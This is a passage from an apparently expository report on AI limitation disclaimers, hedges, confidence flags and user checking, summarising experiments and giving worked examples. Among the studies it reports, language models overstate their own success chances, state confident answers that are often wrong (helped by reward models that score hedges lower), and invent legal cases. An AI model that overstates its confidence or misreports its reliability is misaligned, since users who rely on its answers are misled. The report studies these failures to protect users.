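A disclosure about a system's limits can name the tasks or topics on which the system often fails, rather than just say "AI can make mistakes." Researchers have tested both general and specific warnings.

### What general warnings change

The most direct test of the standard wording is the trial with medical students mentioned earlier, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026). The researchers gave 186 fourth-year students three cases that each fitted two diagnoses. After students chose one, they saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, arguing for the other. Some also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

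Students in both groups took little of the advice, which left little overreliance for a warning to reduce. On a scale from 0 (ignoring advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), they averaged 0.15, half the usual figure in earlier research on advice. The result is also imprecise, since its 95% confidence interval is compatible with warned students changing their diagnosis anywhere from about 8% to 32% of the time. Because the cases were ambiguous, students who followed the AI were not necessarily wrong to do so.

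Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used questions with right answers, so they could tell whether the advice was correct. They asked 400 people to solve two logic problems from the US law school admission test (LSAT) and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong, and answered again. One group saw the advice unchanged, and a second saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw it with the model's least certain words highlighted. A fourth saw an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left people to work out the conclusion.

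The table shows what people did on the logic problems when their first answer differed from the advice. The last two columns combine the first two to show how often people would decide well if the advice were right half the time or 90% of the time. For example, with highlighting and advice that is right 90% of the time, people would decide well 0.9 × 52% + 0.1 × 62% = 53% of the time.

| Advice shown with | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Good decisions, advice right 50% of the time | Good decisions, advice right 90% of the time |
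|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 66% | 44% | 55.0% | 63.8% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 63.5% | 69.5% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 60.5% | 58.5% |

Highlighting and implicit answers reduced overreliance. People also seemed to follow correct advice less often, though those drops were not statistically significant. If the drops are real, the same intervention could help users of an inaccurate system but harm users of an accurate one. This assumes people would react the same way to a more accurate system.

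The disclaimer was the only intervention that significantly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad, and it did so only on the logic problems. This result is fragile because it was barely significant (*p* = 0.04) and was one of 36 comparisons between an intervention and unchanged advice, of which one or two could have looked significant by chance. The disclaimer also went beyond "AI can make mistakes" by telling people to verify the answer and adapt it to their problem, and by explaining that the model might not know their full situation. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect over time.

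People's own confidence was no substitute for a good warning. On the logic problems, their confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they chose correctly.

A warning can also make people trust AI less without protecting them from a particular falsehood. In the first experiment in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), most of the 603 participants read a misleading article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some first read a 174-word passage on why AI systems produce biased or false text. They trusted AI-generated information less than other readers did, but the article influenced their views about as much. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, placed after the article, had no significant effect on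 trust or on the article's influence.

A second experiment, with 620 people, found the same pattern with a longer passage. But a 77-word correction after the passage did reduce its influence. The correction said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it listed criticisms of the theory. Among people who read both, the researchers could no longer detect any influence from the passage.

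Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who saw only the passage distrusted the source but did not know enough about economics to find the flaws. Chatbot users are often in the same position because they ask about things they don't know. The chatbot can correct a mistake only if it recognises it, and in that case it should have given a better answer in the first place. A disclosure of its limits can at least show users which answers are more likely to be wrong.

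### Naming the weak spots

The best-known test of this approach is Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. 225 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. One group worked alone, and a second saw an AI's suggestions. A third saw the suggestions plus a message whenever an item was of a type the AI often got wrong, such as a message that the AI confused two kinds of bird 80% of the time. Each person judged 30 items. Ten were of these types, and the AI got seven of them wrong. It got only one of the other 20 wrong.

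In two of Blanchard and colleagues' three tasks, people who saw these messages were significantly more accurate than people who worked alone. But in all three tasks, their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people who saw the AI's suggestions without messages. Each task had two groups of cases where the AI was weak, and the messages significantly improved on the suggestions alone in only one of these six groups, telling red-bellied woodpeckers from red-headed ones. People without any AI also did better on those woodpeckers than people who saw only its suggestions, so the messages mostly undid harm that the AI had caused. Blanchard and colleagues are therefore too generous in crediting the messages with improving error detection and appropriate reliance in all three tasks.

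The messages may have helped with woodpeckers because people could look at the bird again and decide for themselves. Fake reviews are harder to judge. The AI was right about only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Since every review was either genuine or fake, participants could have been right 80% of the time on those reviews by reversing the AI's answer. They didn't take advantage of this, and the researchers suspect that the messages didn't make clear enough what to do. They recommend that such messages be actionable, simple, and limited to failures that are common or serious.

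With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed modest benefits. But it tested the messages under favourable conditions, since 70% of the flagged suggestions were wrong. If a real chatbot gets 10% of questions wrong on its weakest topic, nine in ten warnings on that topic will accompany a correct answer.

Two later studies also found a gap between knowing a system's limits and using it well. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught people where a language model tended to fail. This helped people anticipate the model's errors, but the researchers did not find that the training improved the accuracy of the person and the model working together.

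The other study, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), compared a generic disclaimer with cards describing particular risks of using chatbots for health information. Among 500 participants, the cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, and cards specifically about health lowered it further than general ones. But overall, people did not become more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. The cards were associated with higher confidence among people who knew more about AI, and with lower confidence among people who were less inclined towards analytical thinking.

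A fall in confidence could reflect better judgement, because in the group with the generic disclaimer, people who understood language models less were more confident about when to rely on them. Zhou and colleagues did not measure what participants did afterwards. The cards also got more attention than the disclaimer, because participants had to wait five seconds, rate each card and write a short reflection. Some of the fall in trust may have come from this extra attention rather than the cards' specific content.

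### The decline of medical disclaimers

Newer AI models released between 2022 and 2025 included fewer disclaimers in their answers to medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models from those years. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the single 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 12.4% for models released in 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The researchers counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one, not advice to see a doctor.

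They regard the decline as a loss of protection, because people may mistake a fluent answer for advice a clinician has approved. But the protection was uneven from the start. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, so people asking whether two drugs were safe together had almost no protection to lose.

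The decline may also have removed uninformative disclaimers that users were likely to ignore. Disclaimers are useful mainly if they appear more often when answers are dangerous, but they may not follow that pattern. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no linear correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 gave a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful.

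Later studies show that models still often tell people to see a professional. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on real patients' questions. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked ten chatbots about back pain and counted either kind of statement as a disclaimer. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models and counted the two kinds separately.

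| Study | Questions | Answers that state the system's limits | Answers that advise seeing a professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 models | 500 common medical questions | 0.97% | Not counted |
| Reis and colleagues, July 2025 | 227 descriptions of undiagnosed symptoms | Not counted separately | 97% |
| Zhang and colleagues, November 2025 | 25 questions about back pain | 82.8% for either kind | 82.8% for either kind |
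| Flathers and colleagues, 2026 | 19 mental health cases, described in three ways | About 11% | About 85% |

Grok 3's results show how much the definition of a disclaimer matters. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in its answers, while Reis and colleagues found that 89% of its answers clearly advised seeing a professional. The questions also differed, and people describing undiagnosed symptoms are more likely to need a doctor.

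"See a doctor" is more useful than "I'm not a doctor" because it tells people what to do. It can also convey urgency, and all four models in that study gave more urgent advice for more serious symptoms. But most also advised the majority of people with minor complaints to see a professional. If nearly every answer includes this advice, users may learn to skip it or make appointments they don't need.

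Medical images are a greater concern. Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots did much worse on images than on text, yet only 28% of answers about images included a disclaimer of either kind. They used only five deliberately difficult cases, and rates vary widely between models. For example, *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* found disclaimers in 60.0% to 96.9% of answers about hip X-rays from three older models.

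The disappearance of the standard "I'm not a doctor" sentence is probably a small loss. Warnings about the tasks a model does badly would be more useful, and putting that sentence back into every answer wouldn't provide them.

### Whether a model knows its own limits

Recent evidence suggests that if a designer asked the model what it does badly and put the reply in the disclosure, the reply would be too optimistic, though it might sound plausible.

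In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), language models predicted whether they would succeed at particular tasks. All were overconfident, although most could distinguish likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except among Anthropic's Claude models. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on how models assess themselves, reports that smaller models tend to be overconfident on all kinds of tasks, and larger models mainly on difficult ones.

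A model can therefore be right about which tasks are harder for it and still overstate how well it does them. Suppose it predicts 95% accuracy on questions about office hours and 85% on questions about tax, but the true figures are 90% and 60%. It could fairly warn users that it is less reliable on tax, but if it claimed 85% accuracy there, it would hide most of its errors. Designers can use the model's predictions to decide which topics to test first, but any figures in the disclosure should come from the tests.

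Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models became more overconfident about their chances of success as they worked through tasks with many steps. After failures, some models lowered their estimates and made better decisions, but others did not. A company could try including a model's measured error rates in its instructions so that the model can use them when a user asks about its limits. The company would still need to check that the model reports them correctly.

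### Familiarity and advertising

Users weigh even an accurate warning against their own experience. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of answers wrong. After 20 questions, about two-thirds of users will not have received a wrong answer (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and some of the rest will have received one without noticing. But those questions may have been easy, and users can infer little from them about how the chatbot handles a harder topic they have never tried.

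In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people worked with an AI that made diagrams and got 10%, 30% or 50% of them wrong. They used it less when they saw more errors. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. A wrong date or a false rule is harder to spot than a faulty diagram, so chatbot users may not get this kind of feedback. A disclosure could provide some of it by showing a real example of a wrong answer, though researchers would need to test whether this works.

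Advertising can encourage the trust that a disclosure is supposed to limit. Blanchard and colleagues describe how DoNotPay marketed its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer. The US Federal Trade Commission imposed a $193,000 penalty in its final order in January 2025. Exaggeration may have the most effect on people who know little about AI. In research that the review cites, these people were more receptive to AI because they were more likely to see it as magical.

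There is less evidence that advertising for AI weakens a particular warning. Spearing and colleagues also gave some participants a 169-word passage praising AI systems, which did not significantly change their trust or how much the misleading article influenced them. However, reading a single passage is not much like being exposed to an advertising campaign. Todkar points to a related problem, that users may notice a disclaimer but discount it when the text around it seems useful or authoritative.

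Even a true accuracy figure can mislead if it covers too many topics. A system described as "95% accurate" may be that accurate across all questions but far less accurate on one topic. A company that advertises an overall figure should also publish, next to it, the figures for the system's weakest topics. Its advertising writers should use the same test results as its disclosure writers.

### Rewriting "AI can make mistakes" for a benefits adviser

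A hypothetical public agency runs a chatbot that answers questions about welfare benefits. To write a specific warning, the agency needs to know where the chatbot fails, so it collects 1,000 real questions and has benefits specialists mark the chatbot's answers. The figures below are invented.

| Topic | Answers checked | Wrong answers | Error rate | What a wrong answer can cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
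| Offices and forms | 300 | 3 | 1% | A wasted trip |
| Who can apply | 300 | 9 | 3% | Someone misses out on a benefit |
| How much a person will get | 250 | 15 | 6% | A household plans on the wrong income |
| How a new job affects benefits | 150 | 30 | 20% | Someone has to pay money back |
| All topics | 1,000 | 57 | 5.7% | |

More than half of the errors concern new jobs, although only 15% of the questions do. If users checked 100 answers at random, they would find about six errors, whereas 100 checks of answers about new jobs would find about 20. The agency could therefore replace "AI can make mistakes" with a four-part message that appears only with those answers:

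"IMPORTANT: About one in five of this chatbot's answers about new jobs and benefits are wrong. A wrong answer could leave you with money to pay back. Before you act on this answer, call the benefits office on the number below."

The hazard stated in the disclosure comes from the error rates, and the agency has to check enough answers to trust those rates. With 30 errors in 150 answers, the true rate could plausibly be between 14% and 27%, so "about one in five" is fair but "20.0%" would be too precise. The topic named in the disclosure has to be one that users recognise. "Questions that require several steps of reasoning" might predict errors just as well, but few people would know whether their question was one of them.

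To judge how serious each kind of error is, the agency needs records of what happens to people who act on wrong information, and these records may change its priorities. Suppose that a wrong answer about who can apply costs someone $3,000 in missed benefits, while a wrong answer about a new job costs $300. The nine errors about applying would then cost $27,000, three times as much as the 30 errors about new jobs ($9,000). But a warning about applying would appear beside right answers 97% of the time, so users might soon ignore it. The agency could instead change the chatbot so that whenever it tells people they can't apply, it also offers them the official application.

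The agency also needs to check the instruction, because "call the benefits office" is poor advice if callers wait an hour or the staff make the same mistakes as the chatbot. With an error rate of 20%, the agency should consider sending questions about new jobs straight to its staff until it has improved the chatbot. It should use the warning only if that isn't feasible.

Finally, the agency has to repeat the tests whenever the chatbot or the benefit rules change. If an update cuts the error rate for new jobs from 20% to 4%, the old warning will discourage people from using answers that are usually right. If the update also makes the chatbot worse at calculating payments, the warning will be on the wrong topic.

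## Expressing uncertainty about a particular answer

The benefits agency's warning appears beside every answer about new jobs, although four in five of those answers are right. An uncertainty expression, such as "I'm not sure about this figure" or a highlight over a date, is meant to mark only the doubtful ones. It helps only if the system has some signal of which answers are wrong, and if users notice the expression and respond to it sensibly.

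### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose three chatbots answer the same 100 questions and each gets 75 right: 45 of the 50 easy questions and 30 of the 50 hard ones. The chatbots differ only in the confidence they state.

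| Chatbot | Confidence on easy questions | Confidence on hard questions | Calibration error | Discrimination (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 75% | 0 points | 0.50 |
| B | 90% | 60% | 0 points | 0.70 |
| C | 99% | 90% | 19.5 points | 0.70 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Chatbot B has 1,875 pairs of a right and a wrong answer (75 × 25). The right answer has higher confidence in 900 pairs and the two tie in 825, so the AUC is (900 + 412.5)/1,875 = 0.70.

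Chatbot A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that developers should pay more attention to discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Chatbot C discriminates as well as B does, but it gives 90% confidence for answers that are wrong 40% of the time. A company could fix C by measuring its accuracy and relabelling "90%" as "60%", but relabelling can't help users decide which of A's answers to check.

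### The gap between a model's confidence and its users'

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well users can tell how confident a model is in its answers. The study measured the confidence of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o from the probabilities each model assigned to possible answers. Across the experiments, 301 participants saw the models' explanations but not these probabilities, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

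The models' internal confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. For participants who read the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC was 0.59 to 0.60, and on multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling which answers were correct. A chatbot that pads a doubtful answer with background may therefore make that answer more convincing.

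The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever their internal confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, they kept only the judgements in which the phrase matched that confidence. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, but participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Participants knew little about the subjects and had only the model's reply to go on, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them find a better one.

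Internal confidence is an imperfect guide to whether an answer is correct. Yona and colleagues report that its AUC is typically between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Some wrong answers come with high internal confidence, so a hedge that honestly reflects that confidence will not flag them.

### How well models put their confidence into words

Chatbots in 2023 rarely hedged unless prompted. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models of the time on 284 multiple-choice questions. When asked to express their certainty, most models used confident phrases more often than hedges, and 47% of those confident answers were wrong. The researchers traced this partly to training on human ratings, because raters slightly preferred answers without hedges. A reward model, which learns from such ratings to score answers during training, scored plain statements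 4.03 on average, confident phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises research from 2025 in which models still favoured decisive answers over hedged ones and used hedges inconsistently.

Recent models are easier to assess when they state their confidence as a percentage. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from someone who guesses among four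 options and states 25% confidence each time.

A model can do well on one test and be poorly calibrated on another. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several newer models a quiz about charts and tables. GPT-5.6-sol was right 97.1% of the time, and its average stated confidence was 97.9%. Fable 5 was just as accurate, but its average stated confidence was only 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models on ConfidenceBench, was right 84.3% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 97.8%. A company therefore needs to test a model's stated confidence on the questions its own users ask.

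There is also some evidence on whether stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to state higher confidence when they were right, while Llama 4 Scout was overconfident when wrong. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very easily swayed when explicitly contradicted, so a user who replies "that's wrong" may learn little if it changes its answer. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that newer proprietary models' judgements matched their stated confidence better than older models' did, though the task was judging text, not answering users' questions.

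### How people respond to hedges

The wording of a hedge matters. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most of them saw answers from an AI search engine that was right about four of the eight. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like…".

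| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 58.4%* | 74.2% | – |

*How often participants gave the same answer as the AI without seeing it.

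First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and improved accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant, possibly because people interpreted the two kinds differently. When asked why the system was uncertain, 20.7% of those who saw first-person hedges mentioned its own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. People who saw impersonal hedges more often cited conflicting sources or a hard question.

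The researchers added the hedges at random, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong. They probably helped because so many answers were wrong and participants could look things up. When the AI hedged in the first person, more participants said they had searched the internet (34.1%, against 23.0% when it didn't hedge). But people with hedged answers did no better than people without the AI, so the hedges' main effect was to undo some of the harm from a very inaccurate system.

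Zhou and colleagues studied what people infer from an answer without a hedge by showing 25 participants the beginnings of replies to difficult questions about capital cities. When a reply began with a hedge, participants chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. They relied on confident phrases such as "I'm certain it's…" nearly 90% of the time and on plain statements about as often, so a chatbot that never hedges comes across as sure of everything.

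In a further experiment, groups of 25 people played 50 rounds of a game in which they gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When the AI's wording was always accurate, players made good decisions 97% of the time. In another group, the AI was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. Those players made good decisions only 86% of the time in the later rounds, even though its wording was accurate again. A third group, whose AI had hedged five right answers early on, recovered to 98%. These groups were small, but the results suggest that a new chatbot should err on the side of hedging until its developers have tested its confidence.

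### When most flags are false

A system can flag any answer in which its confidence falls below a threshold, instead of varying the answer's wording. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. If the system flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, it raises 135 flags, of which only 40 (30%) mark wrong answers. The other 95 are false alarms. There are more false alarms than correct flags because the chatbot gives 19 right answers for every wrong one.

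A designer can move the threshold. The stricter flag in the table catches 50% of errors and marks 2% of right answers, while the looser one catches 90% of errors and marks 20% of right answers.

| Flag | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true | Errors missed | Share of unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 45 | 190 | 19% | 5 | 0.7% |
| Original | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 | 1.2% |
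| Stricter | 25 | 19 | 57% | 25 | 2.6% |

The looser flag would find the most errors if users checked every flagged answer, but research on alarms suggests that they won't. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time while they worked on other tasks. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, responding to roughly a quarter of alarms when a quarter were true. If chatbot users did the same, they would check about 9 errors with the looser flag (19% of 45), 12 with the original and 14 with the stricter one, even though the stricter flag catches the fewest errors.

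People respond better to an alarm when they can check for themselves whether it is true. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants, in which between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. When participants could not check the alarms and half or fewer were true, most participants ignored many of them. This "cry wolf" effect was much smaller when participants could compare an alarm with the underlying data, even if doing so took more effort. A heavier workload changed the results.

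Professionals may also cope well with false alarms. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed 495 alerts that two aircraft were on course to come too close. Although 45% were false, the researchers found no sign that this made controllers neglect true alerts. However, controllers often redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded, whereas a chatbot user who doesn't know the subject can't catch an error before it is flagged. The stakes also matter. Stanton and Edworthy (2019), in *Key Topics in Auditory Warnings*, describe research by Bliss in which people responded to highly critical warnings even when many were false. Users may therefore keep heeding flags on drug doses at a rate of false alarms that would lead them to ignore flags on film trivia.

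Making the chatbot more accurate makes a larger share of its flags false. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the original flag would mark 8 wrong answers and 99 right ones, so only 7% of the flagged answers would be wrong. The designer would then have to lower the confidence threshold so that the flag marks fewer right answers, or users might learn to ignore it. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) notes that openness from the agencies that issue warnings can reduce skepticism. A chatbot could be similarly open by telling users, "About a third of the answers we flag turn out to be wrong."

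The original flag is also more accurate than most systems could produce. Under a common statistical model, in which confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers, a system would need an AUC of about 0.93 to match it. With an AUC of 0.79, in the middle of the range that Yona and colleagues report, a flag that marked 10% of right answers would catch only about 22 of the 50 errors, and fewer than one in five of the answers it marked would be wrong.

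### What the absence of a flag means

With the original flag, an unflagged answer has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for answers in general. Someone who reads ten unflagged answers a day would still see an error about every nine days. Users may also take the lack of a flag to mean that somebody has checked the answer, much as participants took plain statements to be confident ones.

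Alarm researchers distinguish between responding to an alarm and trusting that all is well when it is silent. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007), false alarms mainly weaken people's response to the alarm, while missed events mainly weaken their trust in its silence. Chatbot users may not learn to distrust unflagged answers in this way, because they often don't notice when an error has been missed. The designer should therefore state the flag's limits, for instance in the text that opens when a user taps it: "We flag about four in five wrong answers. Check anything important even if it has no flag."

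### Choosing a form

**Verbal hedges** have the best experimental support and fit into a conversation or a phone call, but they are vague. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects studies of how people interpret them. In one study, people took "likely" to mean 72% on average, while in another the middle half of the replies ranged from 55% to 85%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) identifies five expressions with fairly stable meanings: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". It also cites evidence that models assign a higher probability to the same expression when they treat the statement as true. A developer can reduce misunderstanding by tying a few fixed phrases to measured ranges of accuracy, instead of letting the model choose from dozens.

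**Percentages** are more precise, but Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misinterpret numerical uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested showing a single percentage with each answer. In the experiment, 192 people considered eight medical questions, half of which the AI answered wrongly. The percentage did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI or how accurate they were, though it made them less confident in their own answers. Participants who saw it reported searching the internet more when the AI was wrong (51.2%) than when it was right (39.7%), which suggests that a percentage might help people check the answers that are wrong. However, a percentage is misleading unless the company has measured how often answers marked "80%" are right.

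**Marked passages** show readers where the doubt lies, which helps when only one of an answer's ten claims is shaky. But in the same experiment, highlighting the model's least certain words in red raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0% without improving accuracy. People may have taken the unmarked words as confirmed. By contrast, Bo and colleagues found that highlighting reduced overreliance when people worked on logic problems, so designers should test highlighting before using it.

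The highlights can mislead because they were based on the probability of each word, not the probability that a claim is true. A model may assign similar probabilities to "large" and "big" but a high probability to a wrong date. Villavicencio and colleagues also tried a diagram that showed the uncertainty of each step in the AI's reasoning. People who saw it clicked on sources less (31.8%, compared with 55.7% without any uncertainty display) and searched the web less, perhaps because the diagram made them feel less need to check. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that users who notice several doubtful passages in a long answer still have to decide which ones matter. A designer could highlight only claims that would change what the user does, such as a deadline or a price.

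**Declining to answer** prevents overreliance on that answer but also withholds right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. Even with an AUC of 0.85, it would have withheld about 28%. Declining is therefore best for questions where a wrong answer could do serious harm and someone else, such as a pharmacist, can help.

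### Whether hedging makes a good system less useful

Developers may object that hedges lead people to doubt right answers, waste time and use the product less. Kim and colleagues found all three effects in their experiment. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, and people spent about 23 seconds longer on a question when the AI's answer included an impersonal hedge.

In the same experiment, when the AI was right, a first-person hedge reduced the share of participants who answered correctly from 92.2% to 89.2%, a loss of 3.0 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, the hedge raised that share from 43.6% to 52.0%, a gain of 8.4 points. These results roughly imply that first-person hedges increase correct answers overall only if more than about 26% of the hedged answers are wrong, because 0.26 × 8.4 ≈ 0.74 × 3.0. For impersonal hedges, the loss was 11.7 points when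 the AI was right and the gain was 15.2 points when it was wrong, so the break-even point is about 43%.

By this measure, the objection is correct about indiscriminate hedging. If the chatbot in the flag example hedged all 1,000 answers, only 5% of the hedged answers would be wrong, and users would make about 24 fewer correct decisions. Replacing the original flag with a first-person hedge would barely help, because 30% is just above the break-even point. With the stricter flag, users would make about 3.5 more correct decisions per 100 hedged answers. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error, and people might respond differently to hedges they had learned to trust.

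The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If acting on a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the break-even point for first-person hedges falls from 26% to about 3%. A chatbot should therefore hedge an answer about a drug dose even when it has so little doubt that it could leave the same doubt out of a film recommendation.

Yona and colleagues answer the objection differently, arguing that a hedge preserves information that the system would otherwise have to withhold or overstate. "It was probably 1987, but I'm not certain" is still useful to someone writing a pub quiz, and someone writing an obituary would know to look the date up. The hedge is useful only if it reflects the model's doubt about that particular answer, since a model that hedges everything gives the user as little information as chatbot A does.

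## Making it easy for users to check

An agent can use a hedge to tell users that a date is doubtful, but they still have to look the date up. Many won't, even if they understand the hedge and believe it. Warning researchers have found that people may likewise know about a product's danger and how to avoid it, but carry on regardless. This difference between understanding a warning and acting on it is the comprehension-behaviour gap.

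### Why people ignore warnings they understand

Pepper attributes the gap to conflicting motives and even says there is no evidence that warnings affect behaviour. That was an exaggeration even in 1989. The same review describes a 1985 field study by Godfrey, Rothstein and Laughery, in which signs changed how office workers used a telephone, a copy machine, a drinking fountain and a door. People obeyed the sign on the door when another exit was close by, but much less often when obeying took more effort.

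Laboratory research supports this. In *Warning compliance*, a thesis that Wogalter supervised, McKenna (1988) gave participants a chemistry task and a warning to wear a mask and gloves. Fewer complied when doing so took more effort. This is unlikely to be because they understood the warning less well, since the instruction was to wear the same equipment in both cases.

The effort of obeying a warning is part of its cost of compliance. According to *Why Warnings Fail* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2004), people weigh costs against benefits twice, when deciding whether to read a warning and again when deciding whether to comply.

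Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, a one-minute check always finds the error, and the user values their time at 30 cents a minute. Checking is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $6 (0.30/0.05). A user can therefore understand the warning "AI can make mistakes" and still reasonably skip the check when a mistake would cost $4. If a better link cuts the check to ten seconds, which rewording the warning could not do, the threshold falls to $1 and checking becomes worthwhile for many more questions.

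People don't do this calculation precisely, and some skip checks that are plainly worth making. Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for citing cases that AI systems invented, and Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that listed 1,434 cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Looking up a case takes minutes, while citing a fake one can damage a career. These cases show that high stakes alone don't guarantee a check when nothing in the process requires one, although the database doesn't show how many of the people involved knew about the risk, or how many others checked and found the error in time.

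### The influence of other people

In McKenna's experiment, participants complied more when one other person in the room wore the equipment and less when that person didn't, whether complying took a lot of effort or a little. *Extending Knowledge of the Effects of Social Influence in Warning Compliance* (2000) found the same in experiments where the other person was working with the researchers. A larger group also had this influence when most, but not all, of its members complied or failed to comply.

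Purmehdi found an average correlation of 0.33 for social influence in the meta-analysis of product labels. That is equivalent to a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, much larger than the difference for how often people see a label.

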